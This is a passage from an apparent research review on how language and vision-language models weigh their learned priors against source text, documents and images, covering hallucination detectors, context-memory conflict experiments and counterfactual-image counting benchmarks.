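Xu and colleagues' result seems to contradict the success of ALTI+. Ferrando and colleagues had also seen the source contribution fall when they caused hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the part of the translation already written. The results may differ because Ferrando and colleagues disturbed the translation, while Xu and colleagues disturbed the source. But Dale and colleagues found low source contribution in hallucinations that occurred without any disturbance. The attribution methods, language pairs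 and models also differed, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Both findings are compatible with a model that ignores the meaning of the source sentence, since such a model could still draw heavily on two or three source tokens.

Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on these patterns and tested it on 831 translations that people had labelled. Its AUC was 91.4 for German to English and 96.5 for English to Chinese. AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that is not a hallucination, so 50 is chance. Without the measure of how static the contributions were, the AUC fell to 76.6 and 80.0.

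Log-probability reached only 37.7 and 49.8 on the same translations, compared with 83.0 in the experiment by Dale and colleagues. It gave low scores to faithful translations with rare words and high scores to hallucinations made of common words, as one would expect if the score depends mostly on the prior. The test texts were EU laws and TED talks, which differed from the systems' training data, so log-probability may fail on unfamiliar text, where hallucinations are most common.

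### Rewriting what the detector flags

A score can also help repair a translation. When a translation looked suspicious, Guerreiro and colleagues generated alternatives and kept the best one, a method known as detect-then-rewrite.

Dale and colleagues compared different scores for choosing among ten alternative translations of each of 200 sentences. Three people labelled the results. Twenty percent of the original translations were correct. Choosing by ALTI+ raised this to 49 percent, COMET-QE to 54 percent and LaBSE to 56 percent, and all three cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. COMET-QE did well even though it is a poor detector of hallucinations. It doesn't separate them well from milder errors, but choosing among alternatives only requires it to score a good translation above the rest.

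A false alarm does little harm in this procedure. Guerreiro and colleagues found that nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, so false alarms mainly wasted computing time on alternative translations. False alarms matter much more when a person has to check each flag or the system withholds the flagged output.

### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

Suppose a system hallucinates once in 1,000 outputs, and a detector catches 90 percent of hallucinations but wrongly flags 1 percent of other outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are hallucinations, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8 percent, are right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent.

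If the same detector checks a system that hallucinates in 10 percent of its outputs, as some do in low-resource languages, 91 percent of the outputs it flags are hallucinations. Precision therefore depends on the system and the text as much as on the detector. The figures from Dale and colleagues come from a set in which about one translation in eleven was a hallucination, so precision would be far lower on a good system's ordinary output.

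Xu and colleagues ran a small test under more realistic conditions, with 10,000 news sentences translated from English into Chinese. Of the 20 translations that their classifier found most suspicious, 45 percent were hallucinations. Requiring a second detector to agree raised that share to 89 percent for one pair of detectors, which flagged 9 translations, and to 83 percent for another, which flagged 12. The researchers checked only flagged translations, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown.

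Some false alarms come from how a detector learns to recognize hallucinations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, built a detector for translations from Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, into English. No labelled hallucinations existed for this language pair, so they made their own by altering correct English translations. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subjects and objects, and had a model produce loose rewordings. They trained a network to mark the altered words.

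The detector uses the source. It flagged 4.5 percent of the faithful test translations when they were paired with their own Sinhala sentences, and all of them when they were paired with the wrong ones. But it also tended to flag two kinds of valid translation. It learned to flag synonyms because the training data labeled a word like "stated" as a hallucination when a loose rewording used it in place of "said" in the original translation. It could also flag a subject added in translation, because colloquial Sinhala often omits the subject of a sentence and English needs one.

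Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran the detector on eight systems' translations of 1,485 sentences. It flagged 433 translations from one system and 51 from the best. If its false-alarm rate of 4.5 percent carried over, the detector would wrongly flag about 67 translations per system, more than the best system's total. The results therefore don't show whether the best system hallucinated at all, and nobody labelled the translations by hand. The results are more informative about the weaker systems, but the researchers had set the threshold on data in which half the examples were hallucinations, and they acknowledge that the detector flags too much real output.

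### Answers based on a document

Similar detectors exist for language models that answer questions from a document or summarise it. In these tasks, comparing whole texts is less useful, because a faithful answer may use only one sentence of a long document. Several methods therefore use the model's internal activity or measure how its answers change when the document is removed.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared attention to the context with attention to the model's own output. For each attention head and each new token, they calculated

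lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(output))

where A is the average attention weight per token. Suppose a head puts 80 percent of its attention on a document of 400 tokens and 20 percent on the 20 tokens written so far. The averages are 0.002 and 0.01, and the ratio is 0.17. A low ratio is therefore compatible with most of the attention going to the document.

The researchers studied LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 attention heads and so gives 1,024 ratios per token. They averaged each ratio over a passage of the output and trained a linear classifier on these averages to recognise passages that the document did not support. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and people agreed with it in 97 percent of a sample of 70 summaries.

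A classifier trained on question answering had an AUC of 85.3 on summaries, and one trained on summaries had an AUC of 82.0 on question answering. These figures assume that someone has already marked where each unsupported passage begins and ends. When the classifiers judged every run of eight tokens instead, which is closer to real use, the AUC was only about 66 in both directions. A run of eight tokens can mix supported and unsupported words, as an average over a whole translation does.

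The classifier's weights also show that on some heads, a high lookback ratio, meaning more attention to the context, went with unsupported output. The researchers suspect that these heads keep the text consistent with itself and so need to attend to what the model has already written. A classifier that used only the ten heads where attention to the context best predicted faithfulness had an AUC of about 65, compared with 82 to 85 for one that used all the heads.

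Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to guide the writing, a variant of detect-then-rewrite. The model produced eight candidates for the next eight tokens and kept the one with the best classifier score before continuing. This raised the share of news summaries without hallucinations from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. The method can't help when none of the eight candidates is faithful.

Another approach is to ask the same question with and without the document. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers each way and grouped answers with the same meaning. They measured how spread out the groups were by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. For example, the entropy is 1.61 if the ten answers without the document form five groups of two, and 0.33 if nine of the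 ten answers with the document have the same meaning. The drop of 1.28 shows that the document narrowed the model's answers.

A drop near zero can occur either because the model already knows the answer or because it isn't using the document. One model answered "Pacific" with or without the document when asked which coastline Southern California touches. But when asked what the Normans exported, it gave varied answers, such as armour, horses and knights, even though the document said "fighting horsemen". To distinguish these cases, the method also measures how similar all twenty answers are, and a small network combines this similarity with the drop to produce a confidence score. The AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 89 to 96 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 75 to 91 for a larger Qwen model.

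These tests used ordinary reading-comprehension questions. A document that contradicts the model's memory would be harder for this method. If the model gives its remembered answer all twenty times, the entropy doesn't change and the answers all agree, as with the Pacific. If it switches to the document's answer every time it has the document, the entropy again doesn't change, but the answers given with the document disagree with those given without it. The method could therefore assign more confidence to a prior override than to a faithful answer. Checking which answer the model gives in each condition would avoid this mistake.

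Probes are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trained probes on true facts paired with edited versions to detect whether a statement in the context agrees or conflicts with what the model has stored. The probes were right 97 to 98 percent of the time on held-out examples from the same dataset and 80 to 89 percent of the time on three other datasets. Irrelevant text in the context made agreeing and conflicting statements harder to tell apart. According to *CrossHallu* (2026), which tests whether detectors trained in one language work in another, most research on detecting hallucinations from internal states has used English.

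Such a probe can detect a knowledge conflict before the model writes anything. It doesn't predict whether the model will follow the document, because the document's statement conflicts with the model's memory either way.

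## When a document contradicts what the model remembers

To test whether a model follows a document that contradicts its memory, researchers first ask it a question without a document and record the answer. They then ask again with a document that gives a different answer. The second reply may match the document, the remembered answer or neither. The context-following rate is the share of second replies that match the document.

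Many papers report the memorisation ratio instead:

remembered answers / (remembered answers + answers from the document)

Suppose a model faces 100 conflicts and gives the remembered answer 20 times, the document's answer 50 times and something else 30 times. Its context-following rate is 50 percent. Its memorisation ratio is 29 percent (20 of 70), because the ratio leaves out the 30 other replies. A model can therefore have a low ratio and still often fail to give the document's answer.

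Some of these experiments suggest that models often ignore documents, and others suggest that models nearly always follow them. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers made the documents and chose the questions.

### Swapping the answer

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced every occurrence of the answer with another name, date or number, a method called entity substitution. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

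The model was T5, a text generator from Google. The researchers trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The Natural Questions version rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time. The NewsQA version gave the original answer up to 75 percent of the time. Many replies matched neither answer, and in a sample of these, almost half were made up. For example, when a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the phrase as "the oiled bird".

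The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered passage. They did not check whether it could answer without one, so it may have had no stored answer to some of the questions. The memorisation ratio was 30 percent on questions from the training data, 27 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5 percent on questions whose answers had not. Most of the prior override therefore involved answers that the model had recently learned to give in this task. Larger versions of T5 were more prone to it. The ratio on familiar answers rose from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion.

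The altered passages were also harder to read. Human graders judged that the substituted answer fit grammatically in 84 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for the original answers. They chose the substituted answer as correct in 82 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the originals, so even a careful reader would not always give the substituted answer.

In another test, Longpre and colleagues deliberately made the substitutions absurd, for instance by replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations at the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions. A person might do the same, assuming the passage contained a mistake.

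### Passages written to support the wrong answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models were rejecting substituted passages because the passages made little sense. The researchers asked each of eight models for an answer and a supporting paragraph, then had ChatGPT write a new paragraph supporting a different answer. One of these new paragraphs names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites an official government website and mentions a royal palace and numerous museums.

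The researchers checked whether the model's memory was stable by giving it the paragraph it had written and asking the question again. They dropped the question if the answer changed, which happened in 2 to 17 percent of cases on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works.

Entity substitution, tested on the same models, produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and the models often kept their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. They mostly switched to the document's answer when given the generated paragraphs. When a model received two such paragraphs and none supporting its own answer, its memorisation ratio on PopQA was between 1.7 and 15.8 percent. The ratio was higher for seven of the eight models on StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several steps of reasoning, and reached 44.9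 percent for Vicuna-7B.

The models kept their remembered answers much more often when they received one paragraph for each side. The ratio on PopQA then rose to between 43 and 65 percent, which Xie and colleagues describe as confirmation bias. That may be too harsh, because if the two paragraphs cancel out, the answer depends only on the prior, and a Bayesian reader would also tend to keep the remembered answer.

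The effect of order is harder to justify. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33 percent when the paragraph supporting its memory came first and 83 percent when it came second. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

### Documents that are right

False documents are useful in experiments, but people usually give a model documents because its knowledge is missing or out of date. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues therefore collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and, for each one, gave the model an unaltered passage containing the right answer (*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, 2024).

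Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases when a document contradicted them. On average, Llama2-7B switched to the right answer 77 percent of the time and misread the document and gave a new wrong answer 21 percent of the time, about 13 times as often as it kept its old answer.

The models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared in the passage. One passage about the Super Bowl 50 halftime show named Coldplay as the main act, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory and gave the same answer after receiving the passage. When Llama2-7B kept its answer, that answer appeared in the passage in 32 to 88 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 28 percent of all conflicts.

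To test whether this was a cause, the researchers added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept rose from 0.4 to 12.0 percent. Masking the wrong answer in passages that already contained it lowered the share by at most 1.5 points. Kortukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "parametric bias", in which memory interferes with reading. But adding an answer also gives the model another option to choose. Adding a different wrong answer of the same type would show how much of the increase came from memory.

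### Why the results differed

Kortukov and colleagues studied cases where the model's memory was wrong and the document was right, while Longpre and colleagues studied the reverse. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou tested both situations on the same six models. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by different amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. The name Bob Green might become the similar Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

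The models kept their remembered answers 21 to 59 percent of the time when those answers were right and the document was wrong, but only 4 to 7 percent when the answers were wrong and the document was right.

| Document | Memory | How often models kept the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real passage with the answer swapped | Right | Up to 20% (Natural Questions) or 75% (NewsQA) |
| Two generated paragraphs | Right or wrong | 2–16% on PopQA (memorisation ratio) |
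| Real document with the answer altered by degrees | Right | 21–59% |
| Unaltered document | Wrong | 4–7% |
| Unaltered passage (Kortukov and colleagues' experiment) | Wrong | 0.1–6.2% |

One reason for the gap is probably that models are surer of their answers when they are right. In *ClashEval*, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability a model gave its own answer lowered the rate at which it followed the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models also followed the document less often when the document's answer was further from the truth. When the document is correct, the model is usually less sure of its own answer and the document's answer is usually more plausible, so the model is more likely to follow it.

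How researchers write a document also affects whether a model follows it. Xie and colleagues showed this by giving the same models two kinds of text, and they attribute the difference to the coherence of the generated paragraphs. But these paragraphs also tended to repeat the false answer and cite authorities for it, and repetition alone can have a large effect. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave Pythia, a family of open research models, one bare false sentence about a capital city. The models with at least 1.4 billion parameters favoured the false answer in 29 to 54 percent of cases. With a second copy of the sentence, models of every size favoured it in 85 to 97 percent, although the text was no more coherent.

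The remaining differences are harder to separate. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on many of the answers that the test documents later contradicted, whereas the other three teams used general chat models. Xie and colleagues had models choose between the two answers and "Uncertain", so the models could not produce an invented answer like the oiled bird.

### After the model has given its own answer

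Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers have been comparing experiments of different kinds. In some, the model receives only a document. In others, its own answer or text supporting it is also in the prompt, or the instructions specify which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested all these situations on five recent models with PopQA questions. Each document was a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The film's director was Gus Trikonis.)

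The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model followed the document. The first two columns of figures cover about 450 questions. The last covers 100 questions and leaves out replies that gave neither answer.

| Model | Document alone | After answering first | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
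| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When given only the document, the commercial models almost always followed it. Some of these conflicts were easy, because the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly from memory. But Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini also followed the document 97 to 99 percent of the time on the best-known subjects, where their memories should have been strongest. Llama followed it less often, partly because some of the randomly chosen answers were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE given as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

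In the second test, the model answered the question before a new message in the same conversation introduced the false sentence and repeated the question. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document about 14 points less often than in the first test, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. DeepSeek's rate fell the most, but about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer, so it often hedged instead of repeating the answer it remembered.

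Telling a model in a single message what it had said before made less difference. GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2 percent of the time, and Claude 94.2 percent. Jeripity Venkata concludes that real competition arises only when a model has given the answer itself, in its own turn. However, the two-turn version also contained the words "New source disagrees", which the single message did not. That warning could make a model more cautious whether or not it had already given an answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

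When the models had answered first, they followed the context less often for famous subjects. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. From the least viewed group to the most viewed, the context-following rate fell from 95 to 72 percent for Claude, from 95 to 71 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 85 to 54 percent for Llama. Gemini's rate fell only from 96 to 94.5 percent.

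A regression on the logarithm of page views also shows this effect, as a continuous trend. Each one-unit increase, or about 2.7 times as many views, lowered the odds of following the document by 31 to 40 percent, depending on the model. For Claude, ten times as many views would lower the odds by about 59 percent. If Claude followed documents about an obscure film 95 percent of the time, it would follow documents about a film with ten times the views about 88 percent of the time.

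Page views are a stand-in for how often a fact appeared in the training data, which the companies do not publish. Jeripity Venkata also used the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to estimate how settled the fact was. The number of edits had no independent effect, but these were mostly stable facts about films and books. Edits might matter more for facts that change, such as who holds an office.

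Earlier experiments also point to an effect of fame. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one paragraph supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, its memorisation ratio reached 80 percent for the most popular subjects. Longpre and colleagues found that, on familiar questions, T5 was more likely to give a false answer from the passage if that answer named a well-known person.

The results of the single-message test also fit the idea that correct answers are more firmly stored. Llama followed the document on 83 percent of the questions it had got wrong from memory and on 57 percent of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference, perhaps because most of them followed the document nearly all the time in this version of the test.

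### What the task requires

The last column of the table shows how the models responded to different instructions. Jeripity Venkata gave them the same false sentence with one of two requests. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed it almost every time. When told to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed it between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model.

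A model that follows a false document may still be able to recall its own answer. Gemini gave the document's answer 96 percent of the time even after answering from memory, but only 12 percent of the time when told to rely on its memory. DeepSeek and Llama, however, often used the document even when explicitly told not to.

The two requests worked so well partly because the documents were short. *Task Matters* used full passages on questions with more than one defensible answer. One question was about the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributed them to ejected boulders, a plausible contrary passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity. An implausible one attributed them to a dance party held by aliens.

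The researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and counted how often it gave its original answer. It did so 89.2 percent of the time when the passage it was given agreed with that answer, 71.8 percent when the passage was implausible and 33.7 percent when the passage was plausible. This is a much larger failure than GPT-5.5 showed with single sentences, but the tests used different kinds of document as well as different models. A well-argued passage on a disputed question is harder to set aside than a bare statement that someone else directed a film. It may even give a reader good reason to reconsider, although the instructions ruled that out.

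In the same study, prior override occurred even when the models were told to use only the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's memory. All six models did worse on passages that contradicted what they remembered, but the conflict made little difference when they only had to copy out a sentence that answered the question. Copying requires little interpretation, so memory may interfere less.

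Other tasks required the model to report both its own answer and the passage's. Repeating the passage reduced the total number of errors, but the share of errors in which models gave only the passage's answer rose from 32 to 46 percent in one of these tasks and from 23 to 48 percent in another, which supplied a passage for each side. A technique that makes a model follow a document more closely can therefore also make it leave out its own answer.

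Conflicts can also affect the grading of these experiments, because researchers often use a language model to mark the answers. *Task Matters* describes a passage claiming that people can treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. A model was asked whether home treatment is possible, and the expected answer, according to the passage, was yes. The model summarised the passage, and GPT-4o marked this answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. In a sample of 50 answers, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders and 0.90 among the human graders. A grader with this bias would undercount faithful answers whenever the context is false.

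### Testing the same conflict on 31 models

Most of these studies used a few models and asked the question in one way. Fouilhé and colleagues tested how far the results generalise by repeating a 2023 experiment by Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick. The original prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Fouilhé's team ran it on 31 open models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, using 47,299 pairings of a country with a false capital. They also tested five other kinds of facts, such as who wrote a book or who founded a company.

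Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found with T5. The rank correlation between size and the rate of remembered answers was 0.48 for capitals and 0.81 for authors, where 1 would mean that every larger model had a higher rate than every smaller one. But small models often didn't know the answer in the first place. Without a document, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the authors in the test, so their high context-following rates on these questions are weak evidence of how they treat a conflict. The capitals are a better test, since models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew most of them.

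Small models can also copy the document's answer without accounting for the rest of the sentence. When the researchers changed "is London" to "is not London", the smallest Pythia model still favoured the named city over the real capital 97 percent of the time, about as often as before. For the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, the rate fell from 51 to 9 percent.

The effect of frequency was less general. The researchers estimated how common each country's name is in English text and expected models to give more remembered answers for common names. Seventeen of the 31 models met their criteria for this effect. In the largest Pythia model, the rate of remembered answers rose from 11 percent for the tenth of countries with the rarest names to 75 percent for the tenth with the most common. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend.

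Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on enormous amounts of text may store even rare facts firmly. For Qwen3-14B, a simpler explanation is that it gave the remembered capital in under 3 percent of cases for every group of countries, which left little room for frequency to make a difference. That doesn't explain the results for the model's base version (before instruction tuning and other post-training), which gave remembered answers about a quarter of the time for both rare and common countries.

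Post-training had no consistent effect. Averaged over the six kinds of facts, it lowered the rate of remembered answers by 13 points in the Qwen3 models. In the Ministral-3 models, compared with the base versions, the rate was 21 points higher in the instruction-tuned versions and 5 points lower in the reasoning versions. The researchers gave every model plain text without the usual chat formatting, which made the comparison uniform, but the post-trained models may behave differently in a normal conversation.

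### Irrelevant text and small changes of wording

A fluent passage that developed the false claim made all 31 models follow the context more often, with a median increase of 19 points. This supports Xie and colleagues' result, but irrelevant text sometimes had a similar effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed roughly 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters followed the context 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent.

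The position of the irrelevant text also mattered. When the passage about plant cells came before the false sentence, so that the false sentence directly preceded the question, the same model followed the context only 41 percent of the time. In other model families, the irrelevant text often lowered the rate instead, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. The researchers found no single explanation for these differences.

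The wording of the question had the largest effect. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five wordings after the same false sentence. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the question-and-answer version, but it gave that capital 95 percent of the time when the text continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country). Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2 to 95 percent, while the GPT-2 models' rates changed by only 7 to 16 percentage points.

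The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but the main text gives 95. The 95-point difference is the largest among all 31 models and comes from Qwen3-14B, with no irrelevant text in the prompt. The 80 matches a narrower test of the Pythia models alone, with and without the plant-cell text, where there were differences of at least 80 points in how often they favoured the context's answer.

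"Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows, which may be why it brings out the remembered answer. "I learned that the capital of Poland is" suggests new information. With the plant-cell text in place, that prompt led most of the Pythia models to favour the false capital nearly every time. But neither prompt contains an instruction to use the first sentence, so it isn't clear that a model is wrong to write "Warsaw" after "Of course".

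### Believing a false document

A user who wants the true answer faces the opposite danger, that the model will give up a correct answer because a document contradicts it. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o did this 61 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31 percent. Each of the six models was much more likely to adopt a false answer from a document than to reject a true one. These models date from 2024, but the newer ones in Jeripity Venkata's study also followed false sentences nearly every time when not instructed otherwise.

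Wu and colleagues deliberately included many false documents, so their figures do not measure how often models give up correct answers in ordinary use. The results still show that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists false documents. GPT-4o led a popular chatbot ranking at the time but gave up correct answers more often than the weaker Claude Sonnet, which did so 40 percent of the time.

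A document can displace a model's remembered answer even if it doesn't answer the question. Xie and colleagues gave models a single irrelevant passage with questions the models had previously answered from memory. ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" 72 percent of the time and its remembered answer only 10 percent of the time. Llama2-7B gave an answer drawn from the irrelevant text 92 percent of the time.

Wu and colleagues tried a remedy for models that reveal their token probabilities. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and a program keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. On questions for which either the document or the model's memory was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 percent.

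Comparing raw probabilities favours the document, because a model that copies an answer from a text gives that answer a high probability whether or not the text is true. Wu and colleagues therefore compared percentiles. Suppose that an answer from memory has a probability of 0.8, and that 85 percent of the model's other answers from memory have lower probabilities. With the document, the model's answer has a probability of 0.95, but only 40 percent of its other answers with documents have lower probabilities. The answer from memory then has the higher percentile, despite its lower raw probability.

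With percentiles, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.4 percent. False documents misled it in 10.7 percent of cases in this measure, down from 30.4 percent. But prior override increased. The rate at which it gave a wrong answer despite a correct document, after also answering wrongly from memory, rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent.

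## Images and recordings overruled by expectation

A picture can contradict what a model learned in training, just as a document can. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five commercial models pictures of three-legged birds and asked how many legs each bird had. The models answered correctly about 1 percent of the time.

### How a picture reaches the language model

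A vision-language model usually joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes them along with the question, just as it processes text. Some developers attach the encoder to a language model that has already learned from text, and others train on text and images together from the start. Either way, the model has learned from a great deal of text that, for example, birds have two legs.

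Ordinary training does little to make the model check the image. Nearly every bird in its training pictures has two legs, so recognising a bird is enough to predict how many legs it has. Translation systems learn a similar shortcut when the translation so far is enough to predict the next word.

The question asks about "this animal" without naming a bird, so the model has to get the subject from the picture, but it takes the number from memory. Removing the picture would probably change the answer, which would make the model seem to follow the picture closely. Researchers therefore create a counterfactual image by changing one detail and leaving the rest of the picture as it was.

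### Familiar things with one part changed

Vo and colleagues made seven kinds of counterfactual images. Image generators produced the animals and logos, programs drew the rest, and people discarded unclear results. The generators also had strong priors. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

The tested models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, so their training had covered the subjects. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and about 76 percent of their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

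| Subject | Alteration | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of stripes, rings or other parts | 6.1 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | Shapes changed so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.9 |
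| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 |

The illusions inflate the average. Their questions have only two possible answers, and half of the images are unaltered, so 50.9 percent is about what guessing would give. The other six subjects average about 11 percent. The researchers invented the grids, so the expectation there comes from the surrounding cells rather than from memory.

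Some of the errors may be ordinary miscounting. The rows of a Go board are hard to count at a glance, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent on the benchmark. But models also did badly on simpler questions, such as whether a five-legged puma was "an animal with 4 legs". They answered these correctly 25 percent of the time for altered images and 100 percent for originals.

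Removing the background, such as the shoe around a logo, raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and cut the share of expected answers from 76 to 35 percent. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the model to give the familiar answer. The stripes may also be easier to count when nothing else is in the picture. The share of expected answers fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the answers that no longer followed the prior were still wrong.

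Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little. Showing them examples such as five-legged pumas didn't help either, and some models replied that the examples might not be valid. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40 percent and then fell, though harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning. Letting o4-mini crop and enlarge the images raised its accuracy from 23 to 25 percent, partly because it used these tools on only 30 percent of the questions.

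### Smaller counts and newer models

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of images, each showing a normal subject and the same subject with a different number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads. They kept most of the counts small so that miscounting could explain little of the result. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on four-option multiple-choice questions.

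The models averaged 91.6 percent on the normal images and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent, respectively. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal images, at 96.9 percent, but scored 47.5 percent on altered ones, below two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6 percent) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1 percent).

The human scores are slightly inflated because each is based on the majority answer of 25 people. These people had also passed a qualifying test that included altered images, so they knew that strange pictures might appear. When the researchers warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy on those images rose to just 53.8 percent.

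The models gave the usual count in 77 percent of their errors. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, the figure would have been about 33 percent. When models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing an option, it was still about 74 percent. These results don't prove that expectation overrode the image, because a model that overlooks an added ear will also report the usual number.

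Images with parts removed are better evidence of expectation overriding the image than images with parts added, because a model that gives the usual count for a three-legged cat has to report a leg that isn't there. The models gave the usual count for 64 to 67 percent of images with parts removed and 22 to 36 percent of images with parts added. Counting ability still matters, since accuracy on altered images was 69 percent when the right answer was two and 20 percent when it was seven or more.

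Model size had no consistent effect across these studies. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better on altered images in most of the families they tested, but not in Gemma-3. Vo and colleagues found the opposite in Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, where larger models gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones.

Alzahrani and colleagues normally ran the models with reasoning switched off. When they switched it on in four open models, average accuracy on altered images rose by only 3.8 points. They did not test reasoning in the two commercial models, so those models' scores may understate the accuracy users get.

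### Whether the model saw the change

A model may give a wrong answer about a counterfactual image because it didn't recognise what was in the image, lacked the relevant knowledge, or tends to avoid absurd statements. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates these explanations with four tests. One example uses a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must judge |
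|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A normal picture of the statue | Whether, by common sense, the statue holds a torch or a sword |
| Perception | The altered picture | Whether the picture contains the statue, and whether it contains an umbrella |
| Commonsense bias | The altered picture and a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword | Whether the statue holds a sword or a torch, going by the sentence |
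| Language prior | The altered picture alone | The same, going by the picture |

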